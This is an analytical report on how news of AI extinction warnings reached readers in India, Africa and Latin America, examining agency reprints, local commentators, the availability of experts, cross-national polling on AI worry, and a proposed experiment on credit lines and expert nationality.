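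Reprints can be hard to recognise. The website Africa.com credits *Humankind Is Already Losing Control Of AI. We Need A Plan* (2026) to "SG Editor", but a line above the text, which may be a byline or a picture caption, names Hadas Gold, CNN's AI correspondent. One link has passed through a filter that companies use to screen email, which suggests that someone pasted the article from an email, perhaps one from CNN. The opening paragraphs refer to the *Dune* novels, a survey of American adults and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly, but contain nothing about Africa.

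In Brazil, the website of IHU Unisinos, an institute at a Jesuit university, carried *Os principais criadores da IA alertam para o perigo de extinção*, a report on an American group's 2023 extinction statement. It gives the views of the British scientist Geoffrey Hinton and describes him as having spoken "to EL PAÍS" a few weeks before, so it is very probably a translation from the Spanish newspaper.

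A publication's nationality can also mislead readers about where opposition to the warnings comes from. Africa Is a Country, a site for political and cultural commentary, published *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026) nine days after the first reports of Coxon's resignation. Its writer, Richard Seymour, is from Northern Ireland, but a researcher who classed articles by publisher would count it as an African rejection of the extinction warnings. Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", the American scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it, and thinks they distract from damage AI is already doing. He also asks why a senior employee would make an "officially sanctioned" statement like Hubinger's, although AFP's Portuguese story reported that Hubinger had given his estimate in a personal capacity.

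### Local authors

*Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) shows what a local author can add. Ajay Kumar wrote it for the Indian financial daily Business Standard on the eve of Gandhi's birthday. *Ahimsa* is the principle of non-violence that Gandhi made famous. Kumar takes Coxon's warning seriously and then asks what India should do.

Kumar sees two dangers, superintelligence and its concentration in the United States and China. He suggests that India set capability thresholds for AI systems, with stricter testing and oversight above each one, much as laboratories take more precautions with more dangerous germs. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, would pay for the testing. He also wants officials to have authority to act quickly when new risks appear, and thinks India could bring other countries together to share information and verify what developers are doing.

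The proposal is limited because Indian rules could keep a dangerous model off the Indian market but could not stop a company in California from training it. Kumar partly concedes this when he notes that India has no frontier AI of its own. His ideas for cooperation between governments are more relevant to that problem. An Indian reader would not have found any of these proposals in AFP's account of the resignation.

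Samrat X and Manoj Sharma (2026) take a more suspicious view in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, published in Newslaundry, an Indian site that often criticises the media. They argue that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still kill everyone. This is a useful correction to many arguments on both sides, because a person's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. But they describe a broad consensus that superintelligent systems may escape control, based on the views of a few company heads and Hinton. They also attribute the 10% estimate to Coxon, while other reports attribute it to Hubinger.

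In South Africa, The Citizen's unsigned editorial *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) warned that rogue AI could disrupt power, transport and food systems unless someone reined it in. The editorial was a local newspaper's own opinion, but its headline and summary were about Coxon. Two days earlier, the country's president had spoken about AI escaping human control.

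At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, Cyril Ramaphosa asked the group's members, which include Brazil, India and South Africa, to set up an international body to check AI independently. The Johannesburg site Scrolla reported the speech, and other outlets could find it in allAfrica's *South Africa: Ramaphosa Warns Artificial Intelligence Could Become Too Powerful to Control* (2026). Ramaphosa attributed the warning to AI's developers, so the evidence still came from abroad, but the proposal was his. A reporter in São Paulo or Mumbai could have used the proposal to ask whether Brazil or India agreed.

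Other local authors worry more about different dangers. In Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke examine how people talk about AI on the continent. The summary contrasts the hope that AI will let African countries leapfrog stages of development with the fear that it will be a new way of extracting wealth from them, but doesn't mention extinction.

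The Indian novelist Arundhati Roy (2026) opens *Apocalypse Now and Then*, an essay published by the magazine Equator, with teachers who can't trust their students' work and publishers who have to investigate new writers. She fears that damage to the relationship between people and language would destroy social coherence. A keyword search could count the essay with Coxon's warning because of its title, although at least its opening is about a different kind of loss.

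Local authors in these articles were writing about extinction within weeks of the resignation, when the news stories quoted almost nobody outside the United States and Britain. Because the articles came from searches, they can't show how much of the printed opinion is local. Academics may be writing little of this local opinion, since researchers wrote only 4% of the articles on AI in Nkoala and colleagues' African sample.

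### Too few experts, or too few calls?

A shortage of local experts is the most sympathetic explanation for the lack of local quotes. Few people have tested the most advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and most of them work in the United States or Britain. A reporter in Lusaka looking for someone with that experience to judge Hubinger's estimate might not find anyone in Zambia.

But newspapers also need people who can explain the arguments and say what their own government could do, and more people can do that. The Spanish summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review, supported by many governments, of the evidence on AI risks, lists the experts on its panel by country. India's was Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Chile's was Raquel Pezoa Rivera of the Federico Santa María Technical University. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria also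 had members. These people helped to assess evidence on the most serious risks, though they don't necessarily specialise in extinction or think it likely.

The New Indian Express, which put a headline about everyone dying on AFP's story, is in Chennai, as is Ravindran's institute, so the newspaper had a suitable expert in its own city. It might have called and got no answer, but there is no sign of that on the page.

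In Spanish-speaking countries, reporters could call the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which researchers founded in February 2023 to work on global catastrophes. In its first nine months it produced a review of how researchers classify AI risks, a report on managing those risks in Spain and a study of how Argentina could feed itself during a nuclear winter. It also contributed to Argentina's national plan for reducing disaster risk. In its strategy document, ORCG argues that no country can protect all of humanity alone, and that several Spanish-speaking countries are well placed to reduce global risks.

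Comparable groups exist in Africa and India. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers working on AI safety and governance, and AI Safety South Africa trains people in Cape Town. Since 2025, India has had an official AI safety institute, which is a network of universities and other bodies.

There is little evidence of how often newspapers quote any of these groups. ORCG's list of its 2023 outreach has articles, videos, infographics and conference talks, but no press interviews. Staff may not have listed them, and the organisation was new. But a group that wanted to show its influence would probably mention an interview with El Tiempo or Clarín.

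An ORCG staff member who works on AI risk in Latin America has proposed studying which voices the media treat as legitimate on AI risk and which they leave out. The proposal on Manifund, a site where people seek money for projects, asked for $26,980 to analyse coverage from 2020 to 2025. It was limited to English-language media, so it would have left out Latin America's Spanish- and Portuguese-language newspapers.

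*Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a Spanish study, comes closer to a suitable count. It used 2,705 articles from six Spanish newspapers, published in the year after ChatGPT's launch, to identify who was speaking about the risks of AI. Some speakers amplified the dangers, while others played them down and tried to discredit the people giving warnings. Researchers could use the same method in Mexico or Argentina and record where each speaker worked, which would avoid the main weakness of the Brazilian count.

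The best sign that a newsroom can find Africans willing to discuss AI catastrophe comes from Nigeria. In *Could AI threaten humanity?*, written for the technology site TechCabal, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether AI could eventually threaten humanity, or even kill everyone. The article, about a 17-minute read, appeared on 24 September, 15 days after the first reports of Coxon's resignation. TechCabal's summary calls the eight "people", not experts, so the article is better evidence of their willingness to talk than of their expertise.

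In India, Brazil and other large countries, the main problem is probably that reporters call too few local experts. In smaller countries, there are probably too few experts to call as well. A news agency could help with either problem. If Reuters or AFP quoted a Kenyan researcher in a story about extinction, every client would receive the quote without having to call anyone. A UN News Service story doesn't need a famous American to satisfy its main readers, and one that allAfrica (2026) carried in July, about a summit on governing AI, has a photograph of the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the Salvadoran diplomat Egriselda López beside Yoshua Bengio.

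### When a local quote is a token

Critics of this remedy can reply that a local quote often adds no information. A desk could add a sentence from a professor in Pune saying that AI has benefits and risks, and leave the rest of AFP's story unchanged. The paper would look less dependent on the agency, and a researcher would count a local source, but readers would learn nothing new about the danger or India's options.

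One specialist in Fermiano and Goerg's study described reporters who call to ask, in effect, "Can you just quickly tell me why this thing is bad?" These reporters have already decided what the quote should say.

A fairly easy way to tell a token quote from a useful one is to delete it. The professor's sentence could be cut without changing the story, but Scrolla's story would lose most of its content without Ramaphosa's proposal. A researcher could apply this test to a sample of stories and count only those in which the local source supplies a fact, an argument or a demand that appears nowhere else in the story.

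The test should not require local sources to disagree with foreign ones or to talk only about their own country. Ravindran might think Hubinger's estimate is about right or nonsense, and either way his reasons would be as relevant to readers in London as in Chennai. AFP asked a professor in Canberra to judge percentage predictions of doom without expecting an Australian angle, and an Indian or Nigerian computer scientist could answer the same question.

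Even a weak quote may have some value, because the reporter now has an expert to call again. An expert's first comment on extinction will often be bland, especially if they have only ten minutes to prepare. By the next warning, the expert may have read more and the reporter may know what to ask. That depends on the paper keeping a reporter on the subject, which many small newsrooms can't afford.

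## Whether readers see the concern as foreign

Readers can call a concern "foreign" in three senses: the story came from abroad, the danger threatens only other people, or Americans are spreading the warning for their own benefit. Believing one doesn't commit them to the others. A Nigerian who sees AFP's name above a story about AI and extinction learns that the story came from abroad, but the credit line is no evidence for the other two. For example, news of a virus in Wuhan reached Lagos largely through foreign agencies in January 2020, and the virus arrived within two months.

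Some readers may not notice that the concern comes from abroad. Amar Ujala's Hindi explainers and Mathrubhumi's Malayalam report carried local credit lines, and only the people named in the articles were foreign.

Nobody seems to have asked people in India, Africa or Latin America whether they regard extinction from AI as a foreign concern. Pollsters have asked these people how worried they are about AI in general and whom they trust to control it.

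### Worry about AI in seven countries

The best figures come from face-to-face interviews, which reach people who are seldom online. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and separate samples in the United States. Between January and April 2025, interviewers outside the United States asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. All interviews in the first seven countries below were face to face. The share who gave no answer comes from the survey's full results (Pew Research Center, 2025).

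| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% | 49% |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% | 34% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% | 6% | 27% |
| Argentina | 39% | 41% | 13% | 6% | 28% |
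| United States (comparison) | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

Brazilians were almost as likely as Americans to be concerned, and Indians less than half as likely. Leaving out people who gave no answer raises India's figure only to 26%. Newspapers in Brazil and India both buy copy from AFP, AP and Reuters, so this shared supply can't by itself explain such a large gap.

The last column is a reason for caution. Nearly half of Kenyans said they had heard nothing about AI, but only 10% gave no answer about their feelings. At least 39% of Kenyan adults therefore gave an opinion on AI despite saying they had heard nothing about it. People who have never heard of AI can't have decided that worrying about it is a Western habit.

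Pew repeated the survey from February to June 2026 with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern was especially common in high-income countries. Brazil is an exception, because 52% of people there were more concerned than excited, according to the Russian news site APN. That is four points higher than in 2025, which could be sampling error. Nigeria was one of five countries where more people were excited than concerned. All the interviews took place before Coxon's resignation.

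Gallup's results look much more positive. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, also found high levels of worry in Western countries.

Much of the difference between Pew's and Gallup's results probably comes from their questions. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025, in which Gallup tried asking whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried". Participants resisted the choice, and one Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup decided to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, and to skip these questions for people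 who had never heard of AI. Someone who felt both happy and worried could say so to Gallup, but would have had to weigh one feeling against the other for Pew.

### Who is missing from online polls

Many other surveys recruit people online, which leaves out much of the population in India or Kenya and over-represents educated people in cities. For a Google-sponsored survey in September and October 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries, including India, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Argentina. It used online panels and "river sampling" (inviting people while they browse other websites), so its Nigerian sample represents only Nigerians with a phone, data and spare time.

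Online polls may also understate worry. In Pew's Brazilian sample, 60% of people aged 50 or over were more concerned than excited, compared with 32% of those under 35. In many countries, people who were online almost constantly were less concerned than everyone else. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI more, with India and Nigeria among the clearest cases. The difference remains after adjustment for age and education, but that adjustment can't recover the views of people who are never online.

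Online polls can still show change over time if they recruit people the same way each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country in the surveys it drew on, by 14 points from 2024 to 2025. Worry was therefore growing among Indians with internet access before the warnings of September 2026.

### Extinction and loss of control

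Very few pollsters have asked about extinction outside rich countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 questions from 50 countries, has 30 questions on extinction, catastrophe and loss of control. They fall into three groups, none of which covers more than ten countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a research review, draws mainly on evidence from North America and Europe and warns against generalising from it.

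The most relevant poll is from the British firm Public First, which surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, including Brazil, India, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Many people described AI "taking control" in their own words. These answers suggest that the fear extends beyond California, but Zhang and Johnson don't break it down by country, so the people who described a takeover could have been mostly from outside India, Africa and Latin America. Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

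One of Gallup's trial interviews gives clearer evidence. A South African business owner called ChatGPT his 15th employee and worried about jobs in his country. He then said, "This thing is gonna kill us", explaining that it knows how people think and what their weaknesses are. He had been asked about hope and worry, not extinction. He said "us" and gave his own reason, so he didn't see the danger as only other people's problem. A single participant can't show how common that view is.

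After the September warnings, Politico commissioned a poll in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. The Azerbaijani site Vesti.az, citing Politico, reported that between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that an average of 12% thought it almost inevitable. There is no comparable figure for India, Africa or Latin America.

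This gap in the polling may itself make the concern look foreign. In 2026, Pakistan's *The Express Tribune* ran "Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity", a story from the Turkish state agency Anadolu. Readers learned what Americans thought about extinction, but the newspaper had no Pakistani poll to put beside it and would have had to pay for a survey to add local figures.

Even in rich countries, extinction from AI was not always a leading worry. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* found that only 9% to 16% of people named robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% named nuclear war. This doesn't contradict Politico's poll, because people can think a risk is moderate and still rank it below several others. But anyone who calls extinction from AI a Western preoccupation should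 specify which Westerners they mean.

### Whose interests the warning serves

Nobody knows whether ordinary readers share the suspicion that American companies exaggerate the danger for profit, but people who already distrust the United States on AI would presumably be quicker to believe it. In 2025, Pew asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The figures combine "a lot" and "some" trust.

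| Country | Own country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | 79% |
| Kenya | 54% | 62% | 61% |
| South Africa | 64% | 50% | 57% |
| Brazil | 36% | 35% | 32% |
| Mexico | 50% | 24% | 38% |
| Argentina | 33% | 35% | 39% |

Nigerians trusted the United States far more than their own country, so an American origin might make a warning more credible to them. Mexicans were much warier of the United States. If distrust of Americans leads people to dismiss the warnings, researchers should look for that effect in Mexico before Nigeria or Kenya.

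*AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in AI brands exceeded distrust by about 50 points on average in Africa, South America and Asia, in surveys up to April 2026. People who trust OpenAI might believe a warning from its staff, or they might assume that such a responsible company has the problem under control.

Some people outside the United States may also think another country has the most powerful AI. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reported that Public First's respondents named China as the leading AI power in 11 of the 15 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa but not India. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reported that, in Pew's 2026 survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to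 regulate AI responsibly. A reader in São Paulo could accept Coxon's warning about American laboratories and still wonder why the story doesn't mention Chinese ones.

### Climate change as a precedent

Indian newspapers faced a similar question with climate change. In *Dividing Climate Change* (2010), Simon Billett examined how four national English-language papers in India covered it in the 2000s. The papers accepted the science, whereas American papers at the time often gave space to people who doubted it. But the Indian papers presented responsibility as a dispute between rich countries, which had caused the problem, and poor ones, which would suffer most from it.

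Those papers treated climate change as a danger to Indians, but they also treated Western demands for Indian emissions cuts as self-interested. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain had made the argument in Delhi in 1991, in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They accused an American research institute of "environmental colonialism" for counting emissions in a way that put India, China and Brazil among the main culprits.

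If AI follows this pattern, Indian papers will accept that AI could kill everyone and argue about who should make the sacrifices to prevent it. In a worldwide slowdown, the United States and China would lose their lead, but India could also lose the cheaper medicine and better schooling that optimists expect from AI. Indian diplomats have objected since the 1960s to a treaty that let only five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they could make the same objection to an AI agreement that let only two countries keep the most powerful models.

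The comparison has limits. By the time of Billett's study, climate scientists broadly agreed about climate change, and an Indian, Rajendra Pachauri, chaired the UN panel that reviewed their work. AI experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction, so an Indian editor has more reason to doubt the danger itself. Billett also studied English-language papers, whose readers were richer and better educated than most Indians.

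### Experiments on distance and foreign sources

Experiments on climate change don't consistently show that a distant danger seems less serious. Alexa Spence and Nick Pidgeon, in *Framing and Communicating Climate Change* (2010), gave 161 people in Britain the same kind of information about either local or distant flooding. Those who read about distant places judged the effects of climate change more severe. They may have pictured poorer countries with weaker defences. A Kenyan who reads about an AI disaster in California might likewise find it frightening because even Americans couldn't stop it.

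The effect of a foreign endorsement can also depend on how people see their own government. In a national survey experiment in Jordan, Sarah Bush and Amaney Jamal (2015) told some people that Americans supported having more women in politics. On average, this didn't change support for the policy. But endorsements, whether American or Jordanian, reduced support more among opponents of the Jordanian regime than among its supporters. If this carries over to AI, a warning from San Francisco could divide Indians by party without changing average opinion. Women's representation is a political demand, though, and readers may judge a claim about physical danger differently.

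Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran the most useful experiments on AI, testing 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which they still considered more pressing. Hoes and Gilardi didn't vary the nationality of the source, and nobody seems to have published a version of the experiments from India, Africa or Latin America.

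*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about extinction won't build a public movement for AI regulation, even though the 2023 extinction statement attracted much attention. If so, a weak response in Lagos could be due to extinction as a topic, and wouldn't show that Nigerians see the concern as foreign.

### The dispute over a Western worry

Some of the best-known critics of the extinction warnings have roots in the regions this report covers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who grew up in Ethiopia and works in the United States, wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) with the American philosopher Émile Torres. They trace the concern to Silicon Valley ideologies that they say descend from British and American eugenics. In their view, the pursuit of superintelligence and the fear of it come from the same small group of people.

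Paola Ricaurte, who teaches in Mexico, made a broader complaint in *Ethics for the Majority World* (2022), arguing that mainstream AI ethics neglects the violence AI systems do to people outside the West, including by extracting their data and labour. She was writing before ChatGPT, so she was not responding to Coxon or Hubinger, but critics of the warnings often repeat her argument about priorities.

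One reply to the view that the concern is foreign is that a worldwide danger gives every country a reason to help prevent it. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), the Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and colleagues argued that these countries would feel the effects of the most advanced systems without having built them, and shouldn't leave decisions about them to others. Kumar's proposals for Indian testing and Ramaphosa's call for an international body rest on similar reasoning. None of these arguments depends on extinction being likely, because even a modest chance of it would be reason enough to act.

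Gebru and Torres may be right about the history of the idea, but neither its origins nor the companies' motives show whether it is true. Their account does give readers a reason to check the companies' claims against independent evidence. Abungu's argument has the same limit as Kumar's, since joining the discussions doesn't give a government power over a company in California.

Governments' concern about AI catastrophe doesn't divide neatly between the West and the rest of the world. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk. India left the word "safety" out of the name of the international summit it hosted in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit, but France had done the same with its own summit a year earlier.

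### Distant laboratories and nearer harms

If a survey found that people in Nairobi regard extinction from AI as an American concern, the news agencies might not be the cause. A Kenyan newspaper with its own correspondent in San Francisco would still be reporting on American AI laboratories.

Politico's poll suggests that people can take the danger seriously even when the leading AI laboratories are foreign. At least 55% of Spaniards saw a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity, although Spain has no company to rival Anthropic or OpenAI. But Spain is a rich country with close ties to the United States, so the same may not be true in Kenya.

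More immediate harms are a more convincing explanation. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse, to help keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. Someone who knows one of those workers has a more pressing reason to object to AI than the risk of extinction. In Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, nearly everyone surveyed in India, Kenya and South Africa was worried about how companies and others handle their data. S&P Global (2026) found that two-thirds of internet users in India thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States.

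Pew's data complicate the point about jobs. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than people in middle-income ones to expect AI to cut jobs. In Nigeria, 27% expected AI to create more jobs and 26% expected it to cut them. S&P Global asked internet users about their own jobs, while Pew asked about employment in general, so both results could be right.

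Readers may also pay less attention to the warnings because they have hopes for AI. According to the South African technology site Stuff, nearly 80% of young people surveyed in 2026 in ten countries, including Kenya, India and Nigeria, expected AI to improve education. A student in Kampala who uses a chatbot because she can't afford a tutor might think a slowdown in AI development is easier for richer people to accept.

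If worrying about nearer harms reduces worry about extinction, people who worry most about their jobs should worry least about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's results make this doubtful for Americans and Britons, whose concern about one kind of harm didn't reduce their concern about the other. A pollster could check it in India by asking the same people about both jobs and extinction.

### An experiment with credit lines and experts

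Comparing national polls can't separate the effect of an agency's name from everything else that differs between countries. An experiment could. Researchers would write one 400-word warning and randomly give each reader one of four versions. For India, they might look like this:

| Version | Credit line | Expert quoted |
|---|---|---|
| A | AFP | Computer scientist at an American university |
| B | AFP | Computer scientist at an Indian university |
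| C | The newspaper's own reporter | Computer scientist at an American university |
| D | The newspaper's own reporter | Computer scientist at an Indian university |

The headline, the facts and the expert's words would be identical. To avoid inventing a quote, the researchers could ask an American and an Indian scientist of similar standing to agree on one statement. Neither should be famous, or the experiment would measure how readers respond to fame.

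Afterwards, readers would answer separate questions for each sense of "foreign". They would say where they thought the story had come from. They would rate how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe for people in India and for people in the United States. The gap between the two ratings would show whether they saw the danger as someone else's. They would also say who would gain most if governments acted on the warning: American companies, the Indian government, people everywhere or nobody.

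The first answer matters because many readers ignore credit lines. If readers of versions A and C were equally likely to say the story came from abroad, the credit line could hardly have made the danger seem foreign.

About 780 readers would be enough to detect a change from 50% to 60% in the share who called the risk serious for India, whether the credit line or the expert caused the change. If a local expert raised that share by 10 percentage points more in a local reporter's story than in one credited to AFP, researchers would need about 3,100 readers to detect the difference reliably.

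Interviewers should run the experiment face to face in English, Hindi and at least one other Indian language, and repeat it in countries such as Nigeria and Mexico, which differ widely in their trust in the United States. If the dependency view is right about readers, those given AFP's version should see a wider gap between the danger to Americans and the danger to themselves. If only the expert's nationality changes the gap, a newspaper could keep its AFP subscription and add a local interview. If neither the version nor the nationality changes it, editors would have to consider whether readers think the risk has little to do with them because of nearer harms or because of what their own government could do about it.
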